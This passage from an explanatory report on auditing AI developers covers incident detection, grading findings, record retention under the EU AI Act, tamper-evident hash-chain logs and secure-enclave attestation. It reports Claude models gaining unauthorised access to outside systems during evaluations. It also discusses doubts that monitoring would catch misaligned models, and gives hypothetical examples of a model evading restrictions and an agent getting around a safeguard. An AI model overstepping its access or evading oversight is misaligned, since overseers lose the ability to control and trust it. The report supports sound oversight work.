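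Coverage depends on a complete list, and a company can fail to compile one even when it searches in earnest. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a further set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR and which contained a fourth incident, from January.

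Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a small test of the method. A scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from evaluations built by one partner, so they are weaker evidence of how well the scan would find a different kind of incident.

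The January incident took about seven months to detect. If Anthropic had calculated its average detection time in July, the figure would have left out that incident because it had not yet been detected. Suppose a company discovers nine failures after one day each and a tenth after 200 days. Its average detection time is about 21 days. If it never discovers the tenth, the average falls to one day, so the company reports a better figure despite worse monitoring. An auditor can avoid this problem by planting, say, 20 harmless test failures and counting how many the company finds within a day.

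The number of exceptions to a rule is hard to interpret, whether it rises or falls. A rise may mean that managers are careless, or that staff have started asking permission instead of quietly ignoring the rule. A fall may mean that the rule has changed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a frontier developer's model technically crossed a risk threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. thezvi accepts that companies sometimes have good reason to relax their rules, but thinks they should need a much stronger justification when an event is pending. An auditor who counts exceptions should list changes to the rules alongside the count.

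For repeat findings, the remedy is to retest every problem the company has marked as closed, including those outside this year's plan.

### Grades of finding

Grading findings helps a board see which ones matter. The international standard for certification bodies divides nonconformities, meaning failures to meet a requirement, into two grades. A major nonconformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one does not. Several minor ones about the same requirement can amount to a major one if together they show a systemic failure. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected each major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only needs to accept the company's plan for correcting it.

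The same completion rate can lead to different grades. If the developer's one unsigned release corrected a spelling mistake and the head of safety had approved it by phone, the finding is minor. It is major if the release was the company's most capable model and the launch team had bypassed the check. The three late signatures might each look minor, but together they suggest that the team can launch whenever it likes.

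Materiality is a related idea from financial auditing. An error in a company's accounts is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on them. Auditors often start from a threshold such as 5% of pre-tax profit, which works because errors in money can be added together. Missing safety reviews have no common unit, so an auditor has to ask whether a regulator, an insurer or a customer would act differently on learning of the failure. They probably would for the unsigned frontier model and wouldn't for the spelling mistake.

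Some laws and contracts require only "substantial compliance", which generally means meeting the essential requirements despite minor departures. A company therefore doesn't fail over a trivial lapse, but the term sets no numerical threshold. A developer that had 39 of its 40 releases signed on time could claim substantial compliance, and whether the claim is fair depends on how serious the remaining lapse was. A workable definition is having no open major nonconformities and a dated plan to correct each minor one. The auditor should still list the departures so that readers can disagree with the conclusion.

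Sometimes the auditor can't reach a conclusion. Financial auditors issue a disclaimer, which means they decline to give an opinion, when they can't get enough evidence and the errors they might have missed could be serious and widespread. If they have enough evidence that the accounts are seriously wrong throughout, they give an adverse opinion instead. A qualified opinion covers a more limited problem of either kind.

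If the developer's release log shows that 20 of the 40 launches had no signature, the conclusion is adverse. If the developer has lost the log for those 20, the auditor should withhold a conclusion, since all of them may have been signed. Readers should treat a withheld conclusion as neither a pass nor proof of failure.

However, the distinction gives a company that expects an adverse conclusion an incentive to lose the log. A framework can reduce this incentive by classing missing logs as a major nonconformity in themselves, and by letting the regulator treat a withheld conclusion as a failure when the company caused the gap in the records.

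### A conclusion that may be right on weak evidence

METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment shows why an auditor should grade the evidence separately from the conclusion. Misalignment here means, roughly, that something in a model's processing pushes it towards behaviour that a fully informed, reasonable person would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from its previous rating of "very low".

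Anthropic built the argument from eight claims. Among them are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment showing up across many situations would probably have come to light, and that the company would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in particular situations. As thezvi explains, the argument splits each kind of risk into three factors:

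risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

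The formula shows why the reason for agreeing matters. Suppose one company's safeguards would prevent 95% of a given harm and another's only 50%. If limited capabilities cut the expected harm to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be, each company's risk also falls to a hundredth. When a more capable model removes that limit, the second company faces ten times the risk of the first. A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities therefore needs a validity condition that ends it when a clearly more capable model comes into use.

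Anthropic relied partly on the idea that it would notice dangerous behaviour in its transcripts. thezvi objects that the company did not notice that its evaluations had unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

How much a report should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the same report would be if its conclusion were false. For example, a reader might start out 90% sure that a company's risk is low, and a low-risk company might have a 95% chance of producing a reassuring report. If a high-risk company would produce one 80% of the time, reading it should raise the reader's confidence only to about 91%. If better methods cut that 80% to 10%, confidence should rise to about 99%. METR's doubt about whether the methods would detect a higher risk suggests that Anthropic's report is closer to the 80% case.

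METR had split its judgment in the same way in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the claim because later evidence supported it, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no".

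METR did not issue formal grades in October, but the grade its view implies depends on the criterion. The finding would be adverse under a criterion that a company's report must adequately support its conclusion. If the criterion were instead that the risk must be low, an auditor asked for a high level of assurance would have to withhold a conclusion, even while privately expecting the company to be right.

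Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but kept its conclusions. Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate reply. It had already conceded some of the review's points by listing, among the limitations of its argument, that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often. In mid-October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). The October reviewers did not have that access because they had started under older terms.

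METR had much deeper access, and its findings were also mixed. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company in that position could be in breach of its own policy even while the danger was small. An auditor would have to report both findings, because a reader who sees only the low risk won't learn that the warning system may have failed.

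Some researchers doubt that anyone can usefully grade such claims yet. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to "verify" or "disprove". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes that outside investigators work more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible so that others can form their own views. Cotra's objection is strong against a pass or fail on whether misalignment risk is low, but much weaker against a finding that the head of safety signed 36 of 40 releases before launch, because an auditor can check that today with a release log and dated signatures.

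## What evidence to record and how long to keep it

An auditor can check whether the head of safety signed every release only if the company still has the release log and the signatures. Audits depend on three kinds of record:

- system logs: entries that software writes automatically as it runs, such as the score the hiring tool gave an application and the time
- the auditee's documents and decisions: what people wrote down, such as the vendor's test results or an email approving a lower cut-off
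- working papers: the auditor's own record of tests performed, evidence seen and judgments made

The log can show that the retailer's cut-off dropped to 70 on 3 June, but only the email shows who approved the change and why. The working papers show how the auditor used both. These linked records form an evidence trail, which lets another person trace a finding back to what somebody observed. Many AI developers would struggle to provide one. Verma and colleagues report that the industry often treats documentation as optional and too time-consuming, and that poor logging makes systems harder to audit.

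### One finding, from the report to the raw output

At the retailer's new store, the tool selected 30% of men and 21% of women, an impact ratio of 0.70, which is below the minimum of 0.80. If the retailer disputed this finding a year later, a reviewer who had no part in the audit would have to check it, working through this table from top to bottom.

| Step | Who holds the record | Fields needed |
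|---|---|---|
| Finding in the report | Auditor | Criterion and threshold, store and period covered, result, date, who signed |
| Judgment | Auditor | Why the auditor counted everyone who applied, evidence pointing the other way, who reviewed the work and when |
| Calculation | Auditor | Test code and its version, input file, result, who ran it and when |
| List of 300 applicants | Auditor, from the retailer | Code number, sex and the source of that information, score, outcome, the query that produced the list |
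| Decision on each applicant | Retailer | Time, score, cut-off in force, any change by a recruiter and the recruiter's name |
| Raw output | Vendor | Time, text taken from the CV, prompt, model version, settings, the model's full response |

Suppose the reviewer picks applicant 212, a woman the tool rejected with a score of 68. If the records contain scores but not outcomes or the cut-off, the reviewer can't tell whether the tool should have selected her. No one can confirm the finding either, because the ratio is 0.70 with a cut-off of 70 but 0.90 with a cut-off of 65. The text taken from her CV would also show whether the tool had garbled a two-column layout, whereas the records above it would show only a low score.

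A vendor that trains its own model can extend the audit trail back to training. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving each data set and training run its own identifier, so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced a model. A vendor that rents a model can't do this, and may not know which version produced a response unless the provider identifies it in each one, as Facchini proposes.

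### Repeating the work and tracking who held the evidence

A result is reproducible if another person can get it again from the same materials. Recalculating the ratio from the stored list should give exactly 0.70. Sending the 300 applications through the model again might not, because many models give slightly different answers each time. Once the provider retires the model, the auditor can't rerun the test at all. An auditor who has to choose should therefore save the original outputs rather than rely on rerunning the test.

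Saved data can still mislead if someone changes it before it reaches the auditor. A chain of custody records who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. This shows who had the chance to alter a record, but detecting an alteration takes other methods. Suppose an analyst at the retailer exports the applicant list and removes 13 rejected women as duplicates before emailing it. Women's selection rate rises from 21 in 100 to 21 in 87, and the ratio reaches 0.80, just enough to pass. Recording the number of rows before and after each step would expose the removal. Better still, the auditor could run the query on the retailer's system.

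### Why records made at the time count for more

In 2004 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, said it preferred records made during the work. Its *Auditing Standard No. 3* observes that people struggle to reconstruct their work months later because staff leave and memories fade. An auditor may use a spoken explanation to clarify written evidence, but the explanation isn't persuasive on its own.

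The board had considered a stricter rule, adapted from California law, that would presume undocumented work had not happened unless the auditor proved otherwise. Accountants objected that if spoken explanations didn't count, nobody could overturn the presumption. The board dropped the presumption but still requires other persuasive evidence that the work took place.

The same reasoning applies to the retailer. If a recruiter says in March that she checked every rejection in October, the auditor is relying on her memory and honesty. A log entry made at each check is better evidence, although she could have clicked "checked" without reading anything. The timestamps can reveal that as well. If they show sixty checks in one minute, she did not read every rejection.

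Analysing early records late doesn't have the same weakness. Anthropic discovered one of its models' unauthorised intrusions about seven months after it happened, by reviewing transcripts it had kept. If the company had deleted them after six months, it could not have found the incident that way.

### Recording what AI agents do

An AI agent acts through tools, so a log of prompts and answers leaves out much of what happened. Suppose the retailer gives an agent access to its email and calendar to arrange interviews, and the agent tells an applicant that no interviews are available when there are plenty of free slots. A record of the calendar's reply might show that the calendar had failed to load. For each action, the log should therefore record the tool the agent called, the information it sent and the result it got back. The agent's explanation is worth keeping, but the calendar's reply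 is better evidence of the cause.

The log should also show what the agent was permitted to do at the time, who granted the permission, and which person or other agent assigned the task. If the agent sends 40 rejections that no recruiter has checked, the auditor needs to know whether it had permission, because either a manager broke the retailer's rule by granting it or the agent got around a safeguard.

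*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are inadequate for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises. At the retailer, a fuller record might include what the recruiter saw before approving a batch of rejections and how long the page was open. That would help an auditor judge whether the recruiter had really reviewed the rejections, but it also means watching employees closely. The retailer could limit the intrusion by recording the approval screen for all rejections but reading times for only a sample.

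### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring tools, so two vendors could keep quite different logs and both argue that they comply.

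Other articles say who keeps the records and for how long.

| Article | Who | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider (the retailer's vendor) | Technical documentation, quality management documents and the declaration of conformity | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| 26 | Deployer (the retailer) | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |

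The technical documentation covers matters such as the system's design, training data and test results. *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, gives the same six-month minimum for logs kept by deployers. The Act also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These rules, like the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027.

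Keeping logs for six months is not enough for a yearly audit. The auditor would find logs for only about half of the retailer's 6,000 applications. The documents kept for ten years would describe how the tool should work, but not what it did with the other 3,000. A more useful minimum is the time between audits plus the length of an audit and the time allowed for disputing the result. For the retailer, that would be 12 plus two plus six, or 20 months.

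### An international standard for logs

A standard could settle some questions that Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, suggests that a log entry can contain the time, the component or person it came from, the type of event, its content and its severity. Normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight can each trigger an entry. Where relevant, the technical documentation must justify the choice of events to log, set out the retention policy and explain what happens if the log runs out of memory.

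Developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. It also treats signs of a possible substantial modification as a category of event, which would help a company notice when an audit finding may no longer hold.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard had reached its final draft by June 2026, while the European one had just gone out for comment. The European standard is the one meant to give companies a presumption of compliance with the Act. Its planned publication date is 30 May 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026), about six months before the rules for hiring tools apply. A vendor that waits for the final text may have to rebuild its logging in a hurry.

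### How financial auditors keep their working papers

The EU's logging rules apply to the companies that make and use AI, while American rules for financial audits apply to the auditors themselves. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the working papers what the auditors did, found and concluded. The papers must show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. They must also include evidence that contradicts the auditor's conclusion on any significant matter. If the retailer's auditor ran a separate test in which changing names made no difference to scores, the auditor would have to keep that result in the file with the ratio of 0.70.

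Auditors must keep the papers for seven years after the report's release. They have 14 days from that date, down from 45, to assemble the final file. After that they may add to it but not delete anything, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter deadline gives auditors less opportunity to alter their papers improperly. It applied first to the largest firms, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and to the others a year later.

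An AI audit framework could adopt most of this with little change, except the rule that financial auditors don't have to copy every document they inspect. For a sample of invoices, they can write down the source, the starting number and the interval, such as every 40th invoice from number 452. This works as long as the company still has the invoices. If the retailer deletes its logs after six months, the application numbers in a seven-year audit file will soon refer to records that no longer exist. The auditor should therefore copy the entries behind each finding, or require the retailer to keep them for as long as the working papers are kept.

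Under PCAOB rules, even financial auditors don't have to record every conversation or interim conclusion. They can generally discard superseded drafts unless the drafts contain information that contradicts the final conclusions.

### The costs of keeping records

Storage is often the smallest cost. If each of the retailer's applications, with its log entries, took up 100 kilobytes, a year's worth would fit on a cheap memory stick. Even the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for security incidents would fill only about 480 terabytes at a megabyte each, which would cost roughly $10,000 a month to store at a monthly price of $20 per terabyte. Protecting and searching the records can cost far more, and the ISO/IEC draft warns that logging can also slow a system down.

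Keeping evidence for audits makes applicants' privacy harder to protect. Applications contain addresses, work histories and sometimes details of illness, and EU data protection law generally lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. A larger archive also gives hackers more to steal. But deleting all sensitive data would delete evidence that auditors need. They can't calculate an impact ratio by sex without knowing applicants' sex, or check whether the tool garbled a CV without seeing the original.

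The retailer could store every score, outcome, cut-off and model version for seven years under code numbers, and keep the list matching numbers to names separately. It could delete most full applications after 20 months but keep a random 300 from each year. If a fault affected 1% of applications, a later auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one example among those 300. The sample would probably not help an applicant who complained in the third year, because her application would have only a one-in-20 chance of being in it.

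### OpenAI and the deleted chats

A copyright lawsuit in New York tested how far such limits can hold. The New York Times and other publishers argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might show users getting the publishers' articles through the service, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats* (2025). In January 2025, Judge Ona Wang suggested that users who heard about the case might delete such conversations.

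On 13 May Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered temporary chats, responses to other companies' software and data that users had asked OpenAI to erase, according to LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve?* (2025). Before the order, OpenAI kept temporary chats and outputs to paying software customers for 30 days, as Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

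Wang's concern about deletion applies to audits as well as lawsuits. Suppose 1% of all chats reproduced a publisher's article, and users deleted half of those but only a tenth of the rest. Only 0.56% of the remaining chats would reproduce an article, so an auditor who studied only those chats would underestimate the rate by almost half.

OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order ignored the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified its breadth. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection, suggesting that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

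The publishers and OpenAI later agreed to end the continuing preservation duty, and Wang approved this on 9 October in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). TechRound reports that the duty ended as of 26 September. But *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) reports that logs already saved under the order remained accessible, and that OpenAI still had to preserve data from accounts the Times had flagged. Chats that users had deleted but OpenAI had saved over the summer were not automatically erased.

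A much smaller archive would have been enough to measure how often ChatGPT reproduced articles. If 1% of chats did so, a random sample of 100,000, set aside before anyone could delete them, would give that rate to within about 0.06 percentage points. But the sample would probably miss most of the conversations a publisher might want to show a court. An audit framework can usually rely on the smaller archive because its designers can decide in advance what to measure. The framework should also require companies to tell users that a court may override a promise to delete their chats.

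### Reading records without keeping copies

Frontier developers have another reason to limit copies, since transcripts and training records can reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive to share with auditors.

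But an auditor who can't keep copies has weaker working papers. Suppose an auditor reads 500 transcripts on a company's laptop and notes that in 12 of them a model evaded a restriction. The company replies that all 12 were deliberate tests. If the company has since deleted the transcripts, a reviewer has only the auditor's notes to check that claim against. Next year's auditor also can't apply a better detection method to the old transcripts, or check whether the 488 that looked harmless really were. If the original auditor saw only an AI summary, even they can't tell what it left out.

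The company could instead keep a sealed copy of exactly what the auditor read for as long as the auditor keeps the working papers. The auditor would hold a list of the items and notes made the same day, and could return with a reviewer to examine the copy again. This would protect trade secrets, but the company would still control the evidence. That is reasonable at the lower assurance levels, where the auditor already relies partly on the company's honesty. An audit meant to detect deliberate deception would need someone other than the company to hold the copies.

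That custodian must also be trustworthy. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the ISO/IEC draft would give outsiders access to logs only if they can store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed. A small audit firm might not meet that condition for a frontier developer's most sensitive records. The firm could keep copies of ordinary documents, such as policies and sign-off forms, and leave the most dangerous material with a specialised custodian that neither it nor the developer controls.

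## How to show that records have not been altered

An auditor who leaves sensitive transcripts with a company needs a way to check a year later that nobody has changed them. A record is tamper-evident if people can detect any later change to it, and most methods for making records tamper-evident use a cryptographic hash.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

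An auditor who has read 500 transcripts on a company's laptop can take away just a 64-character hash of the set. If the company later edits one transcript, the hash will no longer match. The mismatch won't show which transcript changed, so the auditor may prefer to record a separate hash for each one.

### A chain of three log entries

A hash of a whole log file is out of date as soon as the software adds an entry. In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so here is a toy version with scores from the retailer's hiring tool. The rule is to add the score to the previous hash, square the result and keep the last three digits.

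| Applicant | Original score | Original hash | Score after an edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | 83 | (0 + 83)² = 6,889, so 889 | 83 | 889 |
| 212 | 68 | (889 + 68)² = 915,849, so 849 | 48 | (889 + 48)² = 877,969, so 969 |
| 213 | 75 | (849 + 75)² = 853,776, so 776 | 75 | (969 + 75)² = 1,089,936, so 936 |

Suppose a manager changes applicant 212's score from 68 to 48 to make her rejection look less close. Anyone who recalculates her hash gets 969, but the log still has 849. If the manager also replaces 849 with 969, applicant 213's hash is wrong, because it should now be 936 instead of 776. The manager can replace that one too, which makes the chain consistent again, and then only someone who wrote down 776 before the edit can detect the change.

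*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges that anyone who controls both the system's log and the software that checks it can rewrite the hash chain from any point. They can also delete entries from the end, because the earlier entries still form a valid chain. An outsider should therefore hold both the latest hash and the number of entries.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a log for AI agents by tampering with it at ten positions among 10,000 entries. The log's hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. The researchers chose that position deliberately, so the chain would miss far fewer than one in ten edits made at random. It failed more seriously on forks, in which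 someone writes a second version of the log with its own consistent hashes. Forks passed every check until the researchers compared them with hashes stored outside the log.

A log can also appear to have been altered when it hasn't. If two programs write to it at the same moment, both may build on the same previous hash and break the chain. *enclawed* (2026) describes security software for AI assistants that avoids this by making programs write one at a time.

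### Finding one record among a million

To check one entry against the last hash in a chain, an auditor has to recalculate the hashes of that entry and every later one. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker.

For four applications, A to D, the software hashes each one, then hashes A's and B's hashes together and C's and D's together. It then hashes those two results into one hash, called the root, which the auditor keeps. To prove that C was in the set, the retailer supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

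This proof that a record belongs to a set needs two hashes for a set of four records and three for a set of eight, because each doubling adds one. A set of a million needs about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

The auditor never sees A, B or D. However, a hash hides a record only if its contents are hard to guess. If a record contains only a score from 0 to 100, anyone who has the hash can hash all 101 possibilities and see which matches. The software should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

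Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt the contents of each entry under its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets only three keys. This design could also help the retailer delete old applications without breaking the chain, because destroying a key makes the contents unreadable but leaves the hashes in place. However, the keys in each batch derive from a single batch key, which the retailer would have to destroy or replace too. A court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch.

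### Signatures, timestamps and deposits

A digital signature shows who vouched for a record. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for one particular file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If a developer's head of safety signs a set of test results, they can't plausibly deny having signed them unless someone stole the key. But a company's signature on its own log doesn't stop the company from altering the log and signing it again.

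A trusted timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time. The company sends a hash of the record to an outside timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. A sign-off form with a timestamp from 4 June can't have been written the following December. But the company could still have two versions stamped on the same day and later produce whichever one suits it.

Depositing hashes with one agreed outsider prevents this, because the outsider holds a single official sequence. The outsider could be the auditor, a regulator or a public log that nobody can rewrite. If the retailer deposits a hash weekly, someone who controls its records could still rewrite up to a week of entries unnoticed. If the retailer loses its records, the deposited hash shows only that they existed.

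Bindschaedler and colleagues deposited hashes on a public blockchain. They estimate that covering 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper one built on top of it. They think a blockchain is worth using when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. In an audit, both sides have already accepted the auditor as an outsider, so the retailer could email the auditor a hash every night instead.

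The hashing itself takes little time or storage. In tests with mostly simulated events, the recorder typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. With one event for each of the retailer's 6,000 applications, the recorder would take about 0.3 seconds and three megabytes a year.

### Secure enclaves

Hashes protect a test result once it exists. An auditor may also need to know that the test ran as described, on the model the company named. A secure enclave is a sealed area inside a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. Through a process called attestation, the chip can prove to outsiders which software is running inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the steps:

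1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software.
3. The chip signs those hashes together with a random number from the auditor, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. The auditor compares the hashes with those of the published software, which anyone can ideally rebuild from its source code.
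5. If everything matches, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove which model and test produced an audit score. A secure enclave hashes the model and the test, then signs a statement that the model received that score on that test. Readers can check the statement without seeing the model or the questions. If the model later runs in an enclave when serving users, each response can include proof that it came from the audited model.

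Their prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors. Testing a small Llama model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI. Newer graphics chips can be part of an enclave. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of doing this on one generation of these chips in *Confidential LLM Inference*, and Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured it on the next generation in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company.

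*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents another prototype, which produces proofs about how someone trained or tested a model without revealing the model or the data. The prototype in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent's response passed through a particular safety filter.

| Prototype or measurement | Hardware | Added cost |
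|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues: safety tests | Ordinary processors | 2.2 times the price per token |
| Chrapek and colleagues: answering prompts | NVIDIA H100 | 4 to 8% fewer tokens per second |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues: proofs about training and use | Intel processor with an H100 | Under 11% for common operations |
| Jin and colleagues: agent with a safety filter | Ordinary processors | 25 to 38% more time, plus 0.1 seconds per proof |
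| Asad and Grunseid: answering prompts | NVIDIA B200 | 1 to 3% if well configured, 30 to 40% with standard software |
| Asad and Grunseid: training | Eight B200s | 10 to 13% |

These studies used different baselines, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that computing overhead is no longer the main obstacle on recent hardware.

### Trials with two sets of secrets

Staff time is a bigger burden, as a small trial in 2024 showed. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran the trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI to let AISI test a model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of its own, and AISI used five rows of a public biology dataset in place of its questions.

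A researcher wrote the test code using fake versions of the model and data. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it and released only the result. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation, but it protected no real secrets and was far too small to show anything about a frontier model.

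Google DeepMind's 2026 trial with AVERI used real secrets, including questions that no model had ever processed. It also involved secret code. If Google hides part of the code that runs its model, the evaluators can't tell whether that part copies their questions out of the enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting hidden code call only approved functions that can't send data out. But Gemini relied on Google's own functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

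### Forged proofs

An enclave's attestation is reliable only if the chip's keys stay secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines by attaching a device to the memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. With those keys they could forge attestations. They also ran work on an unprotected graphics chip while passing NVIDIA's check.

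Intel says in its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice that its enclaves are not meant to resist such physical attacks. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Chuang and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a machine can break its enclave alone, although Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that this would take collusion between the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer. The need for physical access would keep out most hackers, but not a developer that runs the audit in its own data centre. In the Gemini trial, Google owned both the model and the machines, which used the type of Intel enclave that Chuang and colleagues broke. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with the test, but the attestation alone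 could not rule it out.

Running the test in a data centre that neither side controls would reduce this risk but not remove it, because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from one generation of AMD chips with software alone.

### Unaltered, complete, true and about the right system

An auditor who relies on a record needs to know that nobody has altered it, that nothing is missing, that it was accurate when it was created, and that it describes the system people actually use.

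| Tool | Unaltered | Complete | True when made | About the deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree, with a hash held outside | Yes, from the time of the deposit | Reveals later deletions, but not events that nobody logged | No | No |
| Digital signature | Shows whether the signed file has changed | No | No, but shows who vouched for it | No |
| Trusted timestamp | Shows whether the file has changed since that time | No | No, but rules out writing it later | No |
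| Enclave with attestation | Protects data while the program runs | Covers only what passes through the enclave | Shows which program produced a result, but not whether its inputs were true | Only if responses in use carry matching proofs |

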